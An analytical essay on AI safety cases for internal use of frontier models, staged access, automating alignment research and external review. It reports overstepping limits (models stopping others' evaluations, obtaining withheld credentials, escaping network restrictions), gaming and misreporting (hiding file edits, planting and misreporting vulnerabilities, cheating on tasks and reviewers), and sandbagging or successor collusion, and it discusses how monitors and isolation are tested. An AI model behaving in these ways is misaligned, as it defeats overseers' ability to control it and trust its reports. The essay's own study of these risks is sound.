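The worst behaviour came later, during internal use, when Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also posted internal technical material on a public page against a user's wishes. In other incidents it obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, or edited files without permission and kept the change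 out of the file history.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the misses. Its automated tester struggles to imitate very long sessions, and rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of them. Restricting access to a few people made the review safer but left out most of the situations in which staff would use the model. The one-day limit encouraged testers to look for obvious failures. A longer review would mainly relieve the time pressure and would do less to widen the range of situations tested, because even with more time a small group does not do all the kinds of work that a whole company does.

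Monitoring during training had already shown loosely similar cheating. In the transcripts Anthropic reviewed, the model got round network restrictions to reach the internet in about 1 episode in 10,000. The company was somewhat concerned but did not know whether such behaviour would carry over to real work. A warning sign like this should count against approval until somebody explains it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the new review an important, overlooked detail. It is important because research leadership could have refused. Anthropic describes the review as a coarse check on the most acute risks and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

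### Three stages, each with its own case

The two companies' experience suggests a procedure in which the developer writes a small safety case each time it widens access. OpenAI's formal stages follow a similar order, though the company requires a safety review rather than a full safety case at each step. The table shows one way to carry out the procedure.

| Stage | What the case must show | What the stage adds | How it can mislead | When to stop or go back |
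|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated tests | The isolation holds even if the model tries to leave | Measures of ability and of known bad behaviour | The model may recognise a test; sessions are short and artificial | The model reaches anything outside, or monitors miss misconduct that testers planted |
| Small group, narrow permissions | These users and permissions leave no route to severe harm, even with a misaligned model | Long sessions on real tasks | Users are few and alert; rare failures stay hidden | The model tries to get past a restriction, or engineers retrain it |
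| Wider use | Failures are rare, monitors catch them, and staff can undo the damage | Rare failures and unfamiliar tasks | Records contain only what monitors notice; users check less | A new kind of failure appears, or staff cannot explain an alert |

Isolated testing needs its own safety case, although Google's policy exempts it. An OpenAI model reached the internet during training on 20 September through a flaw in the network settings, and the halt that followed lasted 11 days, according to IT之家.

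In a study in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that do a lot of metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about how someone will judge the work, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of the usual worry, that a model behaves better in tests than at work. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to behave better in real use, so tests are useful for deciding whether a new version is better than the last one. But they are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave, which is the figure a safety case needs. The error can go either way, so a developer can't simply add a safety margin in one direction.

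The safety case for letting the small group use the model is the easiest to make before anyone has used it, because it can rest on permissions. If the model can't publish anything, merge code, change its own monitors or touch the training data of later models, the developer doesn't need to show that the model is well behaved. This removes much of the bootstrapping problem at that stage. The permissions must rule out any action the developer couldn't undo. Within hours or days, even a fairly harmless leak like the NanoGPT entry could no longer be recalled.

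A small group won't see rare failures. Suppose that 50 engineers each run 20 sessions a day for two weeks, which makes 14,000 sessions. If the model tries to get round a restriction in 1 session in 10,000, the chance that at least one attempt occurs is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^14,000 ≈ 0.75

If the model covers up what it did in 1 session in a million, the chance is about 1.4%. These rates are plausible. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts by Mythos Preview to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions, and clear cover-ups by early versions in fewer than 1 in a million coding sessions.

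Access should widen in small steps. After 14,000 clean sessions, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 14,000. At that rate, the next step could have up to about 30 failures if it has ten times as many sessions, or about 6 if it has twice as many. The developer should therefore expect some failures at every step, and its safety case has to show that it could survive them.

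Wider permissions can also make a model look better behaved than it is. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked access it needed for its task, or when a fault stopped it from finishing. If incidents fall after a developer widens access, this may mean only that the model has fewer restrictions to get round.

Conditions for returning to an earlier stage work best if the developer sets them before the new stage begins, when nobody yet depends on the model. In August, OpenAI told staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That is a better default than in June, when on-call staff saw an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face and let the test continue. After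 the attack, OpenAI cut off research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then set up a more restricted route and assessed each job before letting it resume. It also did smaller training runs to gather evidence before starting its largest one.

If a developer returns a model from the pilot to testing, someone must also check or discard the work the model did during the pilot, including any code it wrote. If engineers retrain the model on failures from the pilot, they should hold some of them back for testing. Otherwise a good score may show only that the model has learned the answers. OpenAI reports that models which improved on its incident-based tests also behaved more safely in real use, but it published no figures.

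### When a model helps to write its own case

Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. A misaligned model could use such work to make itself look safer or less capable than it is. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk, because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

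*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic acknowledges the circularity without resolving it. This objection is about half right. The finding of no evidence came partly from software that the model had helped repair, so it can't show that the repairs were honest. The claim about training is more independent, but Anthropic said in April that it was giving this kind of argument less weight for Mythos Preview than it had before.

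This can go wrong even if the model is not scheming. Anthropic's monitoring found that early versions of Mythos Preview, when staff asked them to look for vulnerabilities, occasionally inserted one and reported it as though it had already been there. This happened only inside a sandbox. An assistant that does this, or that claims to have completed steps it did not, could give a developer a result for a test that never ran. The developer would then have a false safety case because its assistant was trying to finish the task.

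*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary, complains that most of Anthropic's published evidence consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers get only days to do their work. The complaint is fair, but developers would find it hard to do without the model's help. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts read hundreds or thousands. No team could have read them all before a decision, least of all in 24 hours. This help is much narrower than having the model do alignment research, but it affects the approval decision more directly.

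### Older models, human checks and verifiable results

An older model can do some of this work. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training and rate how concerning the behaviour in them was. Opus 4.6 had already been in public use without a major incident, so there was independent reason to trust it. It might still miss some of what a more capable model does, and the two probably share some blind spots. Opus 4.6's own assessment also relied partly on Opus 4.6, so using it instead of the newer model makes the circularity less direct but does not quite remove it.

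Human reviewers should read a random sample of the transcripts the model rated clean, as well as those it flagged. Reading only flagged transcripts shows them how many alarms are false, but not what misconduct the model missed. If they read 500 randomly chosen transcripts that the model rated clean and find no misconduct, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model was wrong about fewer than about 0.6% of the transcripts it rated clean. Among 100,000 such transcripts, that could still be about 600. Sampling can therefore show that the model is not grossly misreporting, but it can't rule out rare misconduct.

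People's time may be better spent on the code that turns transcripts into scores, because it is fairly short and every result depends on it. Anthropic warns that as schedules tighten, teams may accept changes to such code that they don't fully understand. If the model under assessment writes a change to the scoring code, the developer could require someone who isn't under deadline pressure to explain what the change does before it is accepted.

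The best remedy is evidence that someone can check without trusting whoever produced it. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its isolation measures by trying to reach the internet or contact agents they are meant to be separated from. If a model finds a hole, engineers can try the attack themselves. If it finds none, the isolation may be good, or the model may have searched badly or held back. A strong model can therefore provide reliable evidence against a safety case but only weak evidence for it.

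A clean result is better evidence if the developer first plants misconduct in the transcripts, without telling the model where, and counts how much of it the model reports. The developer also needs to protect records from the agents they describe. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express. Such records are at least as important in a safety case for internal use, because the log from a pilot is the main evidence for widening access.

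Outsiders can contribute measurements. In reviewing the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew on its own estimate of how long a task the model could complete and on preliminary results from unreleased tests. thezvi reports that Apollo Research is due to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, including that they have not attempted subversion during internal use. Because that claim concerns models already in use, it could support a case for wider use but not for first use.

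These methods work well for showing what a model can do and whether a barrier holds, but badly for showing how the model would behave with more freedom, because nobody can check its intentions by rerunning a test. This is another reason for the early cases to rely on permissions and isolation, and to rely on alignment only after the small group has used the model for a while.

### Whether staged access satisfies the rule or empties it

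A developer can learn from staff use and still satisfy a rule that requires a safety case before use if it grants access in stages, beginning with a pilot. This works if somebody with the power to refuse accepts a safety case for the pilot before it starts, and if that case claims only that the pilot is safe. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that recent escapes by internal models were like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers. Aircraft makers also work in stages. They justify the first test flight by keeping it short and away from towns, then use its results to justify a longer one.

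The rule has no effect if the developer calls the pilot a test and writes no case for it. Whether the rule covers a pilot depends largely on its wording. Google's current phrase, "high-risk", would cover a pilot in which thirty researchers used a new model to automate their work, while its earlier phrase, "large scale", might not have. OpenAI avoids this problem for models at its Critical level by requiring safeguards "irrespective of deployment plans".

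A pilot can also turn into full use without anyone deciding that it should. A reviewer can look for an end date, a limit on the number of sessions, and a record of any model that the company has returned to the previous stage. If code from the pilot goes into production, the company is already relying on the model, even if it still calls the work a pilot.

Mythos Preview went from a small testing group to widespread internal use after one day, with no middle stage. Anthropic published its full argument on 7 April, six weeks later. By then the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic was assessing. The company's policy no longer required a case before use, but *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke a weaker rule, which required it to publish a discussion of the risk within 30 days of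 some internal deployments. If that rule applied, the deadline was 26 March. The essay says it has a stronger argument that early access for selected customers may have counted as a public release, which would have made the discussion due at once.

Even if Anthropic had met the 30-day deadline, its staff would have used the model for a month before the argument appeared. But no developer can make a complete case for wide use before wide use begins, because the rarest failures appear only at scale. A workable rule would let the developer start wide use based on evidence from the pilot, but the approval would expire after a fixed number of sessions. To continue, the developer would have to submit a new case that included everything those sessions had revealed.

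## Using the model for alignment research while its safety is unproven

A developer that must show a model is safe before using it cannot use that model for the research that might show this. Current techniques support only weak arguments that a model is aligned, and several developers expect their models to do much of the work of improving those techniques. Staged access can supply missing evidence about one model, but the developer also lacks a good method for showing that any highly capable model is aligned.

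A developer that uses a model for alignment research before establishing its safety can test the research, but those tests may not show whether the model did something harmful along the way, such as secretly keeping access to the developer's systems. Waiting for a safety case is sensible unless the dangers the research is meant to prevent are already close. People who disagree about early use disagree largely about how close those dangers are and how much the tests can show.

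### What the developers plan

OpenAI has wanted AI to do alignment research since at least 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan, which was to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human ability within four years, then use it to work out how to align superintelligent AI.

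OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, now sets the goal of a general AI researcher by March 2028, with alignment as one of its jobs. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," the company writes. It also admits that it does not know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope recursive self-improvement will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the process.

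Anthropic's researchers describe a similar aim in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They expect that leading developers "may eventually let" AI agents "automate alignment research", and they plan to study automated alignment training on production-grade models. These are the intentions of three researchers, one of them at the University of California, Berkeley, and do not commit the company.

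Google DeepMind's framework could block a plan to use a model for alignment research before its safety is proven. The framework requires a safety case before high-risk internal use of a model at a research level, with no exception for alignment work. OpenAI now has both such a plan and a rule that could delay it, because its Control Room system requires a safety case for agentic research jobs.

### The case for letting the model start early

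In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives one of the fullest arguments for using AI this way. He thinks AI may greatly speed up work on making AI more capable. If safety work still depended on people, who are slow and scarce, he thinks the result would be "a recipe for disaster" unless little safety work was needed or developers held back.

Carlsmith wants developers to aim first for what Leike called an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. He also thinks an AI able to escape its makers' control could probably do this research, so somebody would have models that could help for some period before a disaster. A developer that spent that period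 writing safety cases might miss its best chance to use them for this research.

The argument about lost time is weaker if the rule stops all use of the model, because alignment and capability research then slow down together. Safety falls behind only if capability research continues at a rival or on the company's other models. OpenAI's figures show how easily work can shift to its other models. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

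Competition between developers is the harder problem. If a cautious developer waits six months to use its model, a less cautious one may build a more dangerous model in the meantime, and everyone may have less alignment research to draw on. But every developer can make this argument about its rivals, and it would justify using a model however weak the evidence for its safety. The argument is a good reason to look for a safe way to start early, but not to start without one.

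Supporters of early use also argue that people can check research even when they don't trust the researcher. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, which includes much capability research, they check whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", which includes a good deal of alignment research, they ask whether an experiment is sound and whether a theory fits the data. People have a fairly good record of answering these questions. Their record is much worse in conceptual research, where they can do little to evaluate a claim except think about it. Carlsmith would automate the empirical part of alignment research first, then use the results to build better ways of checking the conceptual part.

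He wants humans to stay involved. An alignment MVP might still need supervision, and people could review its work as it was produced, stepping in only when they saw a problem. He also thinks developers will need to hold back capability research, because even very good alignment researchers would be of little use without time to work.

### Why the results may be hard to check

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues doubt that checking will work well enough. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents works with human researchers to produce the evidence that the next generation is safe, up to superintelligence. They argue that even if no agent is scheming or sabotaging the work, the plan could lead a developer to believe confidently that a dangerous model is safe.

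Their main concern is what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people do it reliably. Judging how well results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much stronger one is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Alignment research requires many such judgements, because researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to measure something else, such as honesty on a test, and judge how much it matters.

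People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the judges miss. Some will be errors that people rarely make. A research agent might, for example, name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce a lot of work, which reviewers may rush through. Existing models already misreport results on hard tasks. According to developers' figures cited in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed a task in 29% of samples.

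Correct results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each giving some evidence that a new model is not scheming. The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. Suppose the reviewer starts at 50%, and each paper's finding is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the remaining chance of scheming is:

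1 ÷ (1 + 3^10) ≈ 1 in 59,000

Now suppose all ten papers share one assumption about how models behave. The reviewer thinks it has a 10% chance of being false, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then about 5% (0.1 × 0.5), roughly 3,000 times higher. Research done by copies of one model is likely to share more assumptions than human research, because the copies have the same training and blind spots.

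Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how normal science succeeds. Science can recover from many bad judgements when later experiments correct them. Physicists, for example, accepted for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments contradicted the idea. In alignment, researchers might discover an error only when a misaligned model is already at work inside the company. This argument seems stronger for the final decision to trust a model, where one error may be enough to cause serious harm. It is weaker for most of the research leading up to that decision, since researchers can still repeat each other's experiments on small, harmless models.

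Errors would also pass to successors. If each generation had a 95% chance of judging the next one correctly, the chance that ten successive judgements were all correct would be about 60% (0.95^10). A later generation might notice an earlier mistake, which would improve the odds. A scheming generation would worsen them, because it would have a reason to approve a successor that shared its aims. It could also hold back its best research, which is harder to detect than false research because nobody knows what the model could have produced.

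### Trusting the model instead of checking its work

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher whose plan influenced the one that Bowkis and colleagues examine, sees the same difficulty. He expects human oversight to fade until researchers are approving work they can't follow. But he reaches a different conclusion, that human researchers should aim to make AI systems good enough to replace them safely, a step he calls passing the buck, and leave the alignment of superintelligence to those AI systems.

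Clymer would have an AI replace human researchers only if it is more capable than they are in every respect that matters for the task, and at least as trustworthy until the task is done. This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because human researchers also want approval and don't always serve the public. A developer could test capability by removing recent safety research from a model's training data and seeing whether the model rediscovers it. Clymer considers trust harder to establish. He prefers to argue that a model that isn't faking good behaviour to begin with will probably try to preserve that behaviour in itself and its successors.

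Clymer's argument can't support first use of a model. His evidence that the model is capable comes partly from staff who have worked with it for several months and found it more competent and reliable than their colleagues. A strict rule forbids that work until the developer has a safety case. The argument also assumes that developers can tell when a model is faking, and evaluation awareness has weakened this part of the alignment argument the most. If they can't tell, training a model to give convincing views on alignment may only teach it what its trainers find convincing. Clymer agrees that detecting faking is the main problem humans have to solve. His plan is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop supervising a model than when to start using it.

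*Automation collapse*, an earlier essay from the UK AI Security Institute's safety cases team, considers a plan in which an AI invents new ways of training safe models. Humans test the resulting models and keep whichever methods work, without studying the methods themselves. The essay argues that this removes less of the need to trust the AI than it seems to, because the developer still needs a reason to believe that the tests would catch an unsafe model. That reason has to cover the AI researcher, research environment and tests together. In effect, the humans have designed an alignment method that includes an AI, and it needs the same scrutiny as any other.

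The alternative is for people to read and judge the AI's own reasoning about why a method is safe. This avoids the collapse, but it requires a stronger model and runs into the checking problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. For this route, the essay argues that the developer should settle in advance what evidence will count and who will do the checking. For the route that relies on tests, it argues for a safety case before automated research begins, partly because such research may also speed up the development of riskier models. The essay is therefore one of the clearer arguments for applying a strict rule to alignment research as well. It implies only that the safety case must show that the arrangement would catch bad results, not that the AI researcher is fully aligned.

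### Anthropic's August 2026 study

Chen and colleagues tested automated alignment research on problems whose answers are relatively easy to check. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train bad behaviour out of small, openly available models. They worked on ten failures, each with its own set of public tests.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
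| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in data or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support |
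| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero. The rules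 barred agents from copying behaviour from a stronger model and disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability.

The best-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Chosen methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they did better in almost all the open-ended audits, in which an AI holds a conversation designed to bring out misconduct. So the agents had not simply learned to pass the tests they were working on.

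Twenty-eight paid human researchers also proposed methods, each with up to eight hours to work. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

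Chen and colleagues say, with good reason, that this is not a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, which exaggerates their ability because the scores are noisy. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, so the agents only had to produce something that worked. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and better incentives, might have done better. The result is useful because it shows that an agent that can keep revising its work to improve a clear score can outdo an expert's first guess, but it doesn't show that the agent has better judgement.

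Of the 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Some involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 became a reported method. The monitor found them only afterwards, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

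The version of the study on Anthropic's alignment blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title is more accurate because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. Chen and colleagues cite the British critique and explain that their tasks are comparatively safe to automate because fixed tests decide what works, so the two papers are largely compatible. A safety case for a new model has to deal with failures nobody has characterised, including a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Until somebody builds a test for such failures, an agent has no score to improve.

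### A separate safety case for safety research

A developer could write a narrower safety case that allows the model to be used only for safety research. This would keep the number of users small and serve a good purpose, but the purpose does not lower the risk of sabotage. Safety research is where a misaligned model could do most to protect itself, since it could weaken the monitors, tests and training methods that its successors will face. Safety research is also hard to separate from commercial development. For example, a better way of training models to follow instructions makes them both safer and more commercially valuable.

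The case should therefore rest on what the model can access and how its work is used. The model might run experiments on small models, as the agents in Anthropic's study did, but without the internet access those agents had and without being able to change the company's real training code or monitors. People would decide whether any result was used beyond those experiments. The developer would also agree not to use the model's findings as evidence in the model's own safety case unless someone had reproduced them without its help. This seems the most promising option, though it gives up some of the benefit, because an alignment method eventually has to run on a large model to be much use.

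OpenAI faced a version of this choice in August 2026. Many research jobs were waiting to move to more secure environments after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work, Help Net Security reports. Safety research therefore resumed sooner under the same protections as other research. This is a better precedent than exempting safety research from the rules, but it worked because the obstacle was engineering time. Priority would not have helped if the obstacle had been doubt about the model's alignment.

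### Less capable models

A developer could instead give alignment research to an older model that already has an accepted safety case. *Automation collapse* recommends less automated methods wherever they would work, because they can use a weaker model, which is available sooner and less likely to be misaligned. A weaker model is also easier to secure and may cost less to run. The danger in the critics' example of ten correlated papers remains, but the risk of deliberate sabotage is lower.

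Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found some evidence that a model can do useful alignment research. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an audit of ten alignment failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

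The result is encouraging but limited. Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so some of the gain may be specific to that audit. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capability. If a developer kept using last year's model on much stronger successors, the gap would eventually be too wide for this evidence to apply. Still, for well-defined failures, a developer that says it needs its newest, unapproved model should have to explain why an approved one is not good enough.

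### Human checking of every result

Checking everything is the simplest approach and works well at a small scale. One person spending a minute on each of Sonnet 5's 2,400 training examples could read them all in 40 hours. Reading them would expose crude sabotage, but it could miss examples that are harmless individually and teach something bad together.

Having people check the models' work becomes impractical once models do most of the research. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. If checking took a third as long as the agents had spent, it would fill every researcher's day. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. These interventions give people a chance to notice problems, but they will become rarer as the agents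 improve. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, an essay on how plans to automate alignment research might fail, warns that handing the work to models could seem fine at first and make people complacent, and that people are already poor at catching errors in what models produce.

A developer could test how well its reviewers catch errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team instructs an agent to hide errors in research papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. A safety case could then include a measured rate of missed errors instead of a promise that people will review the work. If the reviewers missed a third of the planted errors, the developer would have a strong reason to limit the research to questions that an experiment can settle.

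### A fixed share of compute

A developer could also reserve a fixed share of its computing power for alignment research. Carlsmith lists a shortage of compute, staff and time among the ways automated alignment could fail even with capable and trustworthy models, and he offers no solution beyond providing them. Reserving a share would address the suspicion that a permit for safety research is a way of getting a new model into use for everything else. Reviewers could also verify the share from usage records more easily than they could verify anyone's intentions.

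Reserving a share of compute controls how much research the model does, not whether that research is safe, so it can only be a condition attached to one of the other options. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will progress more slowly than capability once the remaining failures appear only in agentic work lasting days, because each experiment will then take far longer than 30 minutes. The share may therefore need to grow, since a fifth of the compute might be enough for short experiments but far too little for long ones. It would still help for longer than the priority OpenAI gave to safety work in August, which stops helping once the other jobs have moved too.

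## Who reviews the case, and what they can check

A promise to widen access in stages, or to limit a model to safety research, means little unless someone checks the argument for each step and can reject it. In a house sale, the seller knows the defects but would rather not mention them, the surveyor is willing to report them but has limited time and access, and only the buyer can refuse the deal. Internal use of an AI model is harder to review than a house sale because the developer is both seller and buyer, so the only party that can refuse also wants the deal to go ahead.

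The table compares six possible reviewers.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Competence | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built the model | Very low, since its own work and deadlines are at stake | Complete | Knows the model best, but shares its own blind spots | Immediate | Can hold the model back, but has little reason to |
| Internal safety group | Partial, since it has the same employer | Nearly complete | High | Hours to weeks | Depends on company policy, and is often only advisory |
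| Board committee | Separate from management, but still part of the company | Mostly what others send it | Rarely technical | Days to weeks | Strong in principle |
| Outside evaluators | Fairly high, though the company usually picks them and sets terms | From a few files to nearly everything | High in testing, lower on how the company works | Weeks to months | None so far, but they can publish |
| Government institute or regulator | High, though open to political pressure | Whatever the law or the company grants | Varies | Slow to set up, sometimes quick to act | Only where the law provides it |
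| Industry standards body | Limited, since its members pay for it | Not yet settled | Could pool expertise | Slow to write rules | Only over members, if they agree to it |

No reviewer does well on every criterion, so a sensible procedure divides the work. The team that built the model answers questions but does not judge the case. The internal safety group does the first full review, because it can start at once and see everything. Outside evaluators test the claims that matter most and send their findings to a body that can refuse approval and does not answer to the people who want to use the model. Developers now have most of these parts, but they rarely send outside evaluators' findings to a body with the power to refuse.

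### The developers' own reviewers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders and only advises other company leaders. Some of its members probably run teams that want the model. OpenAI's newer guidelines for training runs give individual leaders a veto, which is stronger than advice, but one of those leaders is the head of research. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, sits above management. It does not have to meet product deadlines, but it can only act on problems that somebody tells it about.

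Google DeepMind's "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before high-risk internal use, which gives it real power on paper. Because Google's current policy doesn't name the body, outsiders cannot find out whether its members include the people who asked for the deployment, or whether it has ever refused a deployment. Google could name the current body on a web page, which would still let it reorganise its committees without rewriting the policy.

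After the 24-hour review, Anthropic's research leadership decided whether staff could use Mythos Preview. The company also asks employees to review its risk reports. Bowman and colleagues published their 2025 pilot report with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Publishing internal reviews is a good practice that the other two companies could adopt. But the pilot report covered models already in use, and the reviewers had no vote on whether that use should continue.

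In September 2026 these three companies and three others signed a White House accord that calls for similar arrangements. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists four commitments: internal controls, an internal team with the authority to apply them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the team and reads the auditor's reports. The Cato Institute likes that companies can choose an auditor without government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke its public promise. Free choice also lets a company pick a lenient auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has adopted its controls, not whether staff should start using a particular model.

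### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's sabotage and risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are the best public record of what an outsider can check.

For the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below its autonomy threshold. METR interviewed key employees and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument seemed to depend on. METR also asked how the company had checked the accuracy of its monitors, how far training might have distorted the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

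METR then rated 16 of Anthropic's claims. It agreed with 14, mostly agreed with two, and found no fault serious enough to overturn the conclusion that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was with the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might not need to reason explicitly about a simple bad motive, so it could act on one "instinctually" without Anthropic's tests showing it. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since staff would then give it less to do. METR thought such a model might have good reason to wait for a better opportunity or to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving.

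The review process improved Anthropic's report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed its text in the meantime. METR also checked every redaction and found them all justified. Readers of a redacted report normally can't tell whether the weakest step of the argument has been removed, and a check like this is one of the few ways to reassure them. The review did not affect Anthropic's decision to use the models, which it had made months earlier.

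The second review covered Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale. METR examined two versions of Anthropic's report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and again saw unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating partly because the model had a clean record in public use.

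On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. By the time METR published, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, for 73 days, so the claim under review did not cover the model that posed the greatest risk inside the company.

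METR published two further reviews, on 20 October and 5 November, of sections of Anthropic's August report. One covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk whose rating Anthropic had just raised from "very low" to "low". The other covered automated research.

### METR's other work on internal use

Outsiders can also test one claim in a case without reviewing the whole argument. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such testing is probably the best use of a few weeks of an outsider's time, because engineers can reproduce a vulnerability without trusting whoever found it.

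For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also described how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise at regular intervals, regardless of when models are publicly released. Regular reviews suit internal use because there is no launch date to prompt one. However, a company can begin using a new model between assessments.

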